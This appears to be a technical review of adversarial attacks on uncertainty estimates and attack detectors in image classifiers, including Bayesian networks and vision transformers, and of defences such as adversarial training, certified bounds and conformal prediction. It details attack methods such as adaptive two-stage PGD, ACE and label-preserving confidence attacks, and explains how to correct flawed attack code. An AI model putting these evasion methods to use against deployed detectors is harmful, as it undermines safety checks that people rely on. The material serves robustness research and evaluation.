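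The ablations tell us more about the off-data hypothesis than the main results do. Without the noise term, Bayes by Backprop had an AUROC of 0.102 under FGSM, so its sampled features varied less on attacked images than on clean ones. Training with noise raised the AUROC to 0.986. Most of the improvement on the harder cases therefore seems to come from training the network to react to altered pixels. Such a detector may also reject images with harmless sensor noise, but the AUROCs would not show this because they compare only clean and attacked images.

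The last row shows that LiBRe's results depend heavily on where it measures disagreement. Under PGD, the variance of the features separates attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, while the variance of the class probabilities does worse than chance. PGD changes the class probabilities so that the copies agree on the wrong label, but nothing in the attack makes their features agree. The attacks in these experiments targeted only the prediction. An adaptive attack would also try to reduce the feature variance, which is just as easy to differentiate.

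### BATer: comparing hidden layers

Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, also examine the network's hidden layers. Their detector, BATer, passes an image through a Bayesian network several times and compares the outputs of selected hidden layers with those for training images of the predicted class. If an attack has caused the network to classify a cat as an automobile, the hidden layers may still respond differently than they do to real automobiles.

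BATer measures the difference in each layer with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the values in one set have to move to match the other. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images then uses these distances to classify an image as clean or attacked. BATer therefore needs examples of attacks, unlike LiBRe.

On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional VGG16, BATer detected adversarial images with an AUROC of 0.995 for FGSM, 0.980 for C&W and 0.971 for PGD. Randomness seemed essential because, under PGD, the AUROC for individual classes ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 with the Bayesian network but from 0.410 to 0.729 with an ordinary network of the same design. However, the ordinary network supplied only one pass per image, and the comparison does not include other sources of variation, such as an ensemble.

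Li, Hsieh and colleagues had noticed that PGD increases the spread of the hidden outputs, so they also built an adaptive version to keep the scores of different classes close together. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Attacks caught at 10% false alarms | 91.7% | 60.6% |
| Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | 88.1% | 32.1% |
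| Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | 81.3% | 0.2% |

Although the AUROC is still 0.893, a system that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean images would go from catching four attacks in five to catching almost none. BATer did better on MNIST, where it still caught 51.9% of attacks at that false-alarm rate.

Stronger attacks are probably possible, because this one influences the detector only indirectly. Li, Hsieh and colleagues considered it too hard to compute gradients through the repeated passes and the Wasserstein distance. But for single numbers, that distance is the average gap between matching entries in two sorted lists, which has a usable gradient almost everywhere.

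### Errors in the earlier attacks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several of these claims and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks. These mistakes are easy to make because standard attack software is designed for ordinary networks.

The most common mistake was applying the softmax twice. An ordinary network passes logits to the attack software, which applies the softmax itself. A Bayesian network has to apply the softmax before averaging, so it passes probabilities, which the software then puts through a second softmax. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% becomes 23%, and the loss can vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, however right or wrong the network is. This shrinks the differences between predictions and weakens the attack.

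Another mistake was to average the gradients of the sampled networks instead of attacking the averaged prediction, which is what the user sees. If one sampled network gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.9, averaging the gradients of their losses puts about ten times as much weight on the logits of the first network, which is already fooled. The loss of the averaged prediction puts about nine times as much weight on the logits of the second network, the only one still supporting the right answer.

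Large logits also caused a numerical problem. If the right class's logit is 200 higher than the others, the other classes have probabilities of around $10^{-87}$, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, reducing a lead of 200 to 2, and then tested the resulting images on the original network.

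With these corrections, the robustness that Carbone and colleagues had reported on MNIST disappeared.

| Posterior | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Bayes by Backprop | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Bayes by Backprop | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the attacks differed. Carbone and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 and used 15 PGD steps, while Feng and colleagues report a limit of 0.3 for their new test and used 40 steps. Some of the drop must therefore come from the larger attack, and the table does not show how much accuracy would remain at 0.1. In separate experiments with their own networks, Feng and colleagues varied the attack size and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller sizes either.

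They accept the theory but dispute the experiments. A proof about infinitely wide networks can be correct even if the networks people train are too far from its assumptions to benefit.

The cats-and-dogs experiment had further problems. Smith and Gal had left batch normalization in training mode, in which each image's output depends on the other images in its batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images were in separate batches, so the output could reveal which group an image belonged to. The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values at 1, although the values ranged up to 255. This erased most of the picture and made the noisy images look alike, and their epistemic uncertainty was very low.

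Since the noisy images counted as harmless, their low uncertainty made the detector look better than it was. If half the harmless images were noisy and all of them had lower uncertainty than the attacked images, the detector would need an AUROC of only 0.46 on the clean images to reach 0.73 overall. After the corrections, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting uncertain images no longer improved accuracy and that epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

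They also re-tested a method that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make Bayesian networks more robust. The original attack used the gradient of one randomly drawn network and a step size thousands of times larger than the permitted change, so every step pushed each pixel to one end of its range. Under a corrected FGSM attack on MNIST, accuracy fell from 25.3% to 8.6%.

### Average selective accuracy

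Feng and colleagues then ran their own detection tests. Half the test images were clean and half were attacked, and the detector rejected the images with the highest total uncertainty. They computed accuracy on the remaining images at every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and took the mean, which they call average selective accuracy.

Suppose half the images are attacked, and the network classifies all the clean images correctly and all the attacked ones incorrectly. Accuracy without rejection is 50%. A detector that rejects images at random keeps it there, so average accuracy across rejection rates is also 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, raising accuracy on the remaining images to about 67% after it has rejected a quarter of all images and to 100% after it has rejected half. The worst possible detector rejects the clean images first, so accuracy falls to about 33%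 and then to zero at the same rejection rates.

Feng and colleagues put the average at 87.5% for the perfect detector and 12.5% for the worst one, assuming that accuracy changes linearly. The changes are curved, and the exact values are about 84.7% and 15.3%. A reported result of 15% is therefore as bad as possible.

### The two-stage attack

To test detectors properly, Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage adaptive attack called PGD+. The first 40 steps push the averaged prediction away from its original label. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the total uncertainty, while staying within the permitted change from the original image. They found this more effective than using all 80 steps on the label or pursuing both aims at once.

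They applied it to HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and FSVI, a newer variational method that defines its objective on the network's outputs instead of its weights. The MNIST models were small four-layer convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 models were ResNet-18s, for which HMC was too slow. The table shows average selective accuracy in percent. In the "noise" column, half the images have Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the maximum pixel change in the attacks.

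| Dataset and method | Clean only | Noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 99.98 | 99.95 | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 |
| MNIST, dropout | 99.99 | 99.97 | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 99.98 | 99.98 | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 |
| MNIST, FSVI | 99.98 | 98.84 | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 99.37 | 99.35 | 76.97 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 99.40 | 99.36 | 82.38 | 19.78 | 19.89 |
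| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 99.06 | 99.04 | 85.16 | 20.82 | 20.09 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored about 20% under PGD+, far below the 50% expected from random rejection. A user who discarded the most uncertain images would mostly discard clean ones and keep the attacked ones. Ordinary PGD, which ignores uncertainty, lowered the scores nearly as much. This is expected from the bound on mutual information, since a strong attack on the label tends to produce confident mistakes.

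HMC on MNIST is an exception. PGD reduced its accuracy on attacked images to 0.57%, but its average selective accuracy under PGD+ was still 60%, so its uncertainty was useful for detecting some of the attacks. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which is too strong for this result. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC's average selective accuracy fell to 41%, below random but well above the 24% to 29% of the other methods. A more exact posterior may therefore give better uncertainty under attack, as the off-data hypothesis predicts. But this HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and running HMC on a network the size of ViT-Base would take an impractical amount of computation.

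Testing with a weak attack such as FGSM can make a method look more effective than it is. On CIFAR-10, FSVI classified 43.9% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 24.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18, but under PGD the figures were 5.2% and 4.7%. Detection also looked good under FGSM, with average selective accuracy of at least 75% in nearly every row of the table.

### Noise of the same size

Gaussian noise did almost no harm. On CIFAR-10, average selective accuracy fell by at most 0.04 percentage points when half the images were noisy, compared with about 79 points under PGD+. Yet the noise was no smaller than the attack. Its standard deviation was 8/255, so about a third of its values exceeded the largest change the attacker could make.

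A network that still classifies most noisy images correctly will have high selective accuracy whether or not its uncertainty changes, so these high scores do not show that the networks detected the noise. But they show that good performance under noise is a poor predictor of performance under attack, even when both change the pixels by similar amounts.

### Making unknown classes look familiar

The same kind of attack can also target images of unknown classes, where the attacker only has to lower the model's uncertainty about them until the system accepts them. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with an equal number of house-number photographs and attacked only the house numbers. Average selective accuracy fell from 77–81% to about 15%, the worst possible value, because the detectors rejected almost all the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

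HMC again did better on MNIST, where attacked pictures of clothing reduced its average selective accuracy from 84% to 47%, still slightly worse than random rejection. Methods that separate unknown classes well under normal conditions may therefore offer no protection against an attacker who wants an unfamiliar image accepted.

### Gaps in the evidence, and what changes for a ViT

The detection table in *Attacking Bayes* has no deterministic baseline, such as a network that rejects images by softmax entropy. The accuracy results do include deterministic networks, which did about as badly as the Bayesian ones under PGD. The study therefore shows that Bayesian uncertainty usually fails under strong attack, but not whether it fails more or less badly than a deterministic network's confidence.

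All of its networks were also convolutional. PGD+ needs only the gradients of the averaged prediction and its entropy, and a ViT provides both, so replacing convolution with attention is unlikely to stop the attack on its own. The size of the effect could still differ, and the numerical underflow that Mondal and Jagtap describe in adversarially trained transformers could make an attack fail and the defence look successful. The rise in Bayes-ViT's output variance came from attacks that were not designed to keep the variance low.

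Detectors for a ViT could also use more than the class probabilities. BATer's comparison could use the class token after each layer or the attention maps. LiBRe's design could be adapted by copying the last transformer layer, which would leave pretraining intact. In ViT-Base, that layer has about 7 million weights, so 20 copies would have more weights than the entire original network. Prediction with them would take 31 layer computations instead of 12, or about 2.6 times the work.

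Feature variances, class-token distances and attention maps are all differentiable functions of the image, so an adaptive attack could target any of these detectors. Feng and colleagues recommend several checks that apply equally to ViTs:

- Watch the gradients during the attack, since they should not shrink to zero.
- Increase the permitted change until the model breaks. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty.
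- Attack a single network with fixed weights from the posterior, and see whether the resulting images fool the averaged prediction.
- Keep normalization layers fixed at test time, but leave dropout and other intended randomness on.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector that withstands all attacks of size $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands all attacks of size $\varepsilon/2$. Robust detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag a problem with the image and does not have to recover the right label.

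Suppose someone has changed a clean image $x$ by at most 4/255 to produce $x'$. The new classifier searches all images within 4/255 of $x'$ until it finds one that the detector accepts, then returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because $x$ is itself within 4/255 of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most 8/255 from $x$. If the detector is robust at 8/255, it accepts images that close to $x$ only when their label is correct, so the returned label is correct.

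Tramèr shows that a robust detector of adversarial images could be turned into a robust classifier by searching the images near each input for one the detector accepts. No computer could carry out this search, because there are far too many images to try. But the search needs no additional training data, so a robust detector would already contain all the information needed for robust classification. Tramèr uses this result to check whether detectors' claimed results are plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

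If LiBRe's near-perfect detection at 16/255 held against every attack, the search would turn it into an ImageNet classifier with strong robustness at 8/255 after six passes of fine-tuning with random noise. It is much more likely that the detector works against the attacks it was tested on and would fail against some others. Such a detector can still be useful when attackers don't know about it or can't compute its gradients, but anyone claiming that it detects adversarial images has to specify which attackers the claim covers.

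## Attacks on the uncertainty itself, and training against them

An attacker can do harm by changing a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. Many systems use confidence to decide which images a person should check. An attack that lowers confidence in correct predictions makes the system abstain or send reviewers too many images, while one that raises confidence in wrong predictions lets those errors go unchecked. Neither attack changes accuracy, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy will miss both.

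### Two attacks on a risk-coverage curve

Let $\hat y$ be the label that the network predicts for the clean image $x$. An underconfidence attack on a correct prediction solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \ge p_k(x+\delta) \text{ for every class } k.$$

The constraint keeps the label unchanged. An overconfidence attack on a wrong prediction maximises the same probability under the same constraint.

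Suppose a classifier labels five images with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the last label is wrong. An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence of the four correct predictions to 0.55. An overconfidence attack raises only the confidence of the wrong prediction, to 0.99. In both cases the wrong prediction ends up with the highest confidence, so selective risk changes in the same way.

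| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Risk after either attack | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

The average risk rises from 4% to 46%. However, the two attacks would affect a system with a fixed threshold of 0.75 differently. Before either attack, the system answers on three images and makes no errors. After the underconfidence attack it answers on none, and after the overconfidence attack it answers on four and gets one wrong. The risk-coverage curve alone does not show whether an attack makes the system withhold answers or give wrong ones.

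These attacks require the attacker to know which predictions are correct. Without that knowledge, an attacker can still raise or lower the model's confidence on every image. This may not change how the images rank by confidence, but it makes the threshold useless.

### ACE

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined the two attacks in an algorithm called ACE. It takes one gradient step that lowers the confidence of a correct prediction or raises that of a wrong one. If the step changes the predicted label, ACE halves it and tries again, up to 15 times.

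ACE was tested on ImageNet with convolutional networks only. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, for white-box attacks under two limits on how much each pixel value (from 0 to 1) can change.

| Network and uncertainty score | No attack | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, softmax | 69 | 292 | 553 |
| ResNet-50, softmax | 70 | 269 | 555 |
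| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s, softmax | 63 | 134 | 511 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, entropy | 95 | 343 | 623 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, variance | 120 | 371 | 624 |

EfficientNet's accuracy stayed at 77.7%. At that accuracy, the worst possible ordering of predictions gives an area of 558, so the attack did almost as much damage as possible. If a user had accepted only the most confident 20% of predictions, almost all of them would have been wrong. Yet even the larger limit lets the attack change a pixel value by little more than one of its 255 steps.

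The ensemble withstood the smaller attack better than a single network but failed under the larger one. The variance across dropout samples, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, gave no protection. Attacking the softmax of a single pass without dropout damaged the variance score more than attacking the variance directly (624 compared with 453).

ACE also works without access to the target network. Galil and El-Yaniv built the altered images on ten ResNet-50s and tested them on EfficientNet. The area rose from 69 to 185 at a perturbation limit of 0.005. The attacker still had to know the true labels.

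### Lowering uncertainty on every image

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, dropped that requirement. Their attacker minimises or maximises an uncertainty score $U(x+\delta)$ whether or not the prediction is correct. They tested only the minimising version, on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and no ViTs.

One attack directly reduced the variance across sampled networks. Another, the stabilizing attack, pushed the average prediction towards the class it already favoured. This was more effective, because when the sampled networks confidently agree, there is little variance or entropy.

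With changes of up to 8/255, the variance of a five-network ensemble fell to about $10^{-6}$ and that of networks trained with dropout to about $10^{-4}$. Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust method, whereas the ensembles in the ACE experiments held up better than single networks. The ACE experiments tested whether correct predictions still ranked above errors, while Ledda and colleagues measured the size of the variance, which shows only how certain the model appears. A threshold set on clean images would probably accept predictions with either variance.

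### Results on vision transformers

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested a ViT-Base and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Their main attack, which is black-box, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the confidence in the desired direction without changing the predicted label. The "maximum miscalibration" attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, as ACE does. Accuracy stayed at 88.1% for the ResNet and 93.5% for the ViT.

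| Attack | ResNet-50, confidence | ResNet-50, ECE | ViT-Base, confidence | ViT-Base, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 88.2% | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 40.4% | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 97.4% | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 43.1% | 0.616 |

The ViT was no safer than the ResNet. A larger ViT was hardly better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.531 under the maximum miscalibration attack. The overconfidence attack lowered the ViT-Base's ECE because the network had been underconfident, so ECE can improve while an attacker makes wrong predictions look more certain.

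Lowering confidence is also much easier than raising it. For ViT predictions with about 90% confidence, lowering confidence by ten percentage points took a median of nine queries to the network, while raising it by the same amount took 884. An attacker therefore needs fewer queries to flood a system's reviewers with low-confidence predictions than to hide its errors by raising their confidence.

Label-preserving attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones because they don't have to push an image across a class boundary. On the ResNet-50, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.998 for the ordinary version of the black-box attack, 0.902 for the underconfidence attack and 0.781 for the overconfidence attack.

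Attacks can also corrupt confidence in models that answer questions about images in free text. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked seven internal confidence measures in four models on three benchmarks, keeping the whole answer unchanged. In 83 of the 84 combinations, the attack made confidence worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The attacker knew which answers were correct, but a version without this knowledge also defeated the two measures it was tested on.

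### Adversarial training

The standard defence against label attacks is adversarial training, which solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr].$$

Each training step first attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. With a ten-step attack, training takes about eleven times as much computation. The network also usually becomes less accurate on clean images, since it can no longer rely on patterns that are useful but easy to disturb.

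Adversarial training partly protected Obadinma and colleagues' ViT against maximum miscalibration attacks. It lowered ECE under attack from 0.616 to 0.519 on CIFAR-100, from 0.415 to 0.229 on Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and from 0.519 to 0.320 on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, it also lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Training on confidence attacks instead lowered clean accuracy on that dataset by only about one point, but ECE under attack fell only to 0.537.

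Compression scaling, a simple rescaling that maps low confidences to higher ones, looked much better. It reduced the ECE under attack to 0.137 on CIFAR-100 without any loss of accuracy. It works because the network is right about 94% of the time, so high confidence is usually justified. But it doesn't repair selective prediction, because it largely preserves the order of the confidences, and errors that an attacker has moved to the top of the ranking stay there.

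Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp and found no significant benefit from adversarial training. At a limit of 0.005, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 570, compared with 553 for the ordinary network. At 0.0005, however, AdvProp had a substantial benefit, with an area of 145 instead of 292. AdvProp is also a weak test of the defence, because its main purpose is to improve accuracy on clean images.

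### The argument that robust labels protect uncertainty

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that training against label attacks also protects uncertainty. Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Suppose a fraction $z$ of images that look like $x$ belong to class A. Ordinary training then leads the network to predict a probability of $z$ for A. If an attacker can shift this probability by $\beta$ in either direction, the adversarial loss for a prediction $\alpha$ is

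$$-z\ln(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\ln(1 - \alpha - \beta),$$

and the best prediction is

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network should predict 0.74. This value is underconfident by design, because a prediction close to 1 would give a very large loss on attacked images of class B. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that an overconfidence attack starts further from its target because the initial entropy is higher. They also point out that, with two classes, entropy is highest exactly at the boundary between them, so an underconfidence attack cannot reach the maximum if no permitted change can move the image to that boundary.

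The theorem proves only that the network is less confident on clean images. It treats $\beta$ as fixed, but uncertainty is better protected only if the attacker's influence shrinks. An image can also move very close to a decision boundary without crossing it, so the network's confidence can change even when the label is robust.

### Robust but underconfident

The experiments used 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. All 15 CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional. The eight ImageNet networks included two transformers with local attention windows, Swin-B and Swin-L, but no standard ViT. They also included two ConvNeXts, which are convolutional, although Ledda and colleagues count them as transformers.

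They used 150 PGD steps to find the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could reach on each of 8,000 test images per dataset, and they call the difference the uncertainty span. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The next table shows accuracy minus confidence, so positive values mean underconfidence.

| Network | Clean accuracy | No attack | Underconfidence attack | Overconfidence attack | Mean span |
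|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 78.9% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.80 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 76.2% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.93 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 78.0% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0% | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 1.93 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Most of the robust networks are underconfident. Swin-L's confidence is 16 points below its accuracy on clean images, and an overconfidence attack brings the two closer. The robust ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 12 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the ACE experiments, which is 76.0%.

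A network can also have a small uncertainty span because its confidence is uninformative. The ResNet-18 has one of the smallest spans, but its average confidence on clean images is only about 47%, while its accuracy is 86%. A classifier that assigned equal probability to every class would have a span of zero. The span should therefore be read together with selective risk under attack, which the study does not report.

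The attacker still has considerable influence on ImageNet. The maximum entropy for 1,000 classes is 6.91, so a mean span of 1.8 is about a quarter of the full range. Swin-B and the ResNet-50 have the same mean span, which gives little reason to think that attention itself protects uncertainty.

The classification experiments include no undefended networks for comparison. The 2025 journal version in *Pattern Recognition* adds an undefended network for image segmentation, where the mean span was 2.64 for that network and 0.25 for a robust one. But the two networks have different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference.

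The result covers white-box gradient attacks on the entropy of networks with fixed weights, with perturbations of the size used in standard robustness tests, but it does not cover epistemic uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues also mark the CIFAR-10 network that appears best as unreliable, because its design is prone to gradient masking. Adversarial training makes uncertainty harder to manipulate, but neither their experiments nor the ViT results on CIFAR-100 support relying on it alone.

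### Bayesian adversarial training

Adversarial training can also fit a distribution over weights. Adv-BNN, which Xuanqing Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds the attack to the variational objective. In its basic form, it maximises

$$\sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\ln p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, \theta)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\bigr).$$

Without the inner minimum, this is the ELBO of ordinary variational inference. With the attack, the gap between the objective and $\ln p(\mathcal{D})$ is the distance from $q$ to the posterior plus the total log-likelihood lost to the attacks. Training can therefore move $q$ away from the posterior if this makes the network more robust. The spread of the sampled networks then no longer measures only the uncertainty that remains given the data.

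Liu and colleagues tested convolutional networks and reported a clear gain in accuracy under PGD over ordinary adversarial training. In a comment published the same year, Roland Zimmermann adapted the attack to the random weights and found no strong evidence that the Bayesian version was more robust. Feng and colleagues later found the same kind of problem in other tests of Bayesian networks.

Most of this work measures accuracy under attack. An exception is a 2021 method by Matthew Wicker and colleagues, which replaces the sampled attack with a provable bound on the worst-case loss. They report that it can also improve calibration, but they did not test it beyond CIFAR-10. Ledda and colleagues note that robust models with a principled measure of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find. It is still unknown whether Bayesian adversarial training would protect a ViT's uncertainty estimates.

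### A robust ViT with a detector

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble*, built a detector into an adversarially trained ViT. The detector receives the image and a map, computed by guided backpropagation, that shows which pixels influence a network's output. Adversarial changes stand out in this map even when they are invisible in the image. The map adds a learned bias to the detector's attention scores, and the detector outputs a probability that the image is clean.

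The system has one encoder for clean images and one for attacked images, and the detector's output determines how much each contributes to the final features. The system also hides a random subset of patches to remove some of the attacker's changes. It never rejects an image, because a self-driving car has to recognise a road sign even if someone has altered it.

On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues' method reached 90.3% accuracy on clean images and 49.8% on attacked ones. The best convolutional network in the RobustBench comparison reached 93.3% and 71.1%, though with different training data and attacks. Lin and colleagues aim for robust labels, so these figures don't measure how useful the detector's probability would be for abstention. An adaptive attack could also target that probability.

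### Certified confidence

A certificate gives a bound that holds for every permitted change, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The most common method is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and averages the predictions. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of a class, then for every change with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$,

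$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p(x)) - \varepsilon/\sigma\bigr) \;\le\; \bar p(x+\delta) \;\le\; \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p(x)) + \varepsilon/\sigma\bigr).$$

With $\bar p = 0.84$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.125$, the attacked probability must lie between 0.69 and 0.93. This bound holds for any network, including a ViT, but only for its averaged predictions. In practice, the average is estimated from a finite sample, so the bound holds with a chosen high probability instead of certainty. Estimating the average may take thousands of passes per image, and the noise usually lowers clean accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues review work that extends such bounds from confidence to worst-case calibration error.

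Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid the noise and the retraining. They divide predictions into confidence bins and bound the calibration error of each bin under attack by

$$\text{clean error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}} + L\varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is the number of images in the bin. The second term allows for sampling error and equals 0.14 for 100 images. $L$ is the largest gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels, measured at the clean images in the bin.

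CalCErt's bound is an estimate, not a strict guarantee, because the gradient can be larger at a nearby point than at the clean image. The second term also does not cover accuracy lost when an attack changes labels, which can happen in bins with confidence below one half.

Fillioux and colleagues tested three sizes of ViT on 11 medical datasets. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the validation images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, depending on the attack. It held less often on the other three. For the two smaller ViTs, the bound differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, a gap too large to confirm good calibration.

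The certified changes are also tiny, with $\|\delta\|_2 \le 0.1$. By comparison, moving every value by 8/255 in a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 12.

### Prediction sets that hold under attack

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a confidence. It first scores the true label of each of $n$ held-out images, for example as one minus the model's probability for that label. To cover 90% of new images, it sorts these scores in increasing order and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold. The set for a new image contains every class whose score does not exceed this threshold. If the new image and the held-out images are exchangeable (for example, independent draws from the same source), the set contains the true class with probability at least 90%.

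An attack breaks this guarantee by raising the true class's score. Asaf Gendler and colleagues proposed a correction in 2022 that uses smoothed scores. If $q$ is the threshold for clean images, the new threshold is

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \varepsilon/\sigma\bigr).$$

The true class's clean score is at most $q$ with probability at least 90%, and no change with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ can raise such a score above the new threshold. The guarantee therefore holds for every attack within that limit, even one designed with full knowledge of the method. In 2024, Ge Yan and colleagues pointed out that the original guarantee assumed exact averages over the noise, and they added a correction for averages computed from samples.

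The 90% coverage is an average over images, so it can be much lower for a difficult class. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker alters images but does not choose which ones to submit. Someone who submits only images that the classifier already gets wrong can push coverage below 90% without altering them.

The guarantee requires larger sets. With $q = 0.84$ and the same noise and attack size as in the smoothing example, the threshold rises to 0.93. A class then needs a probability of only about 0.07, instead of 0.16, to enter the set, so up to 14 classes can qualify instead of six. The guarantee does not limit the size of the set, and an attacker can still enlarge the sets until the reviewers have too many images to check.
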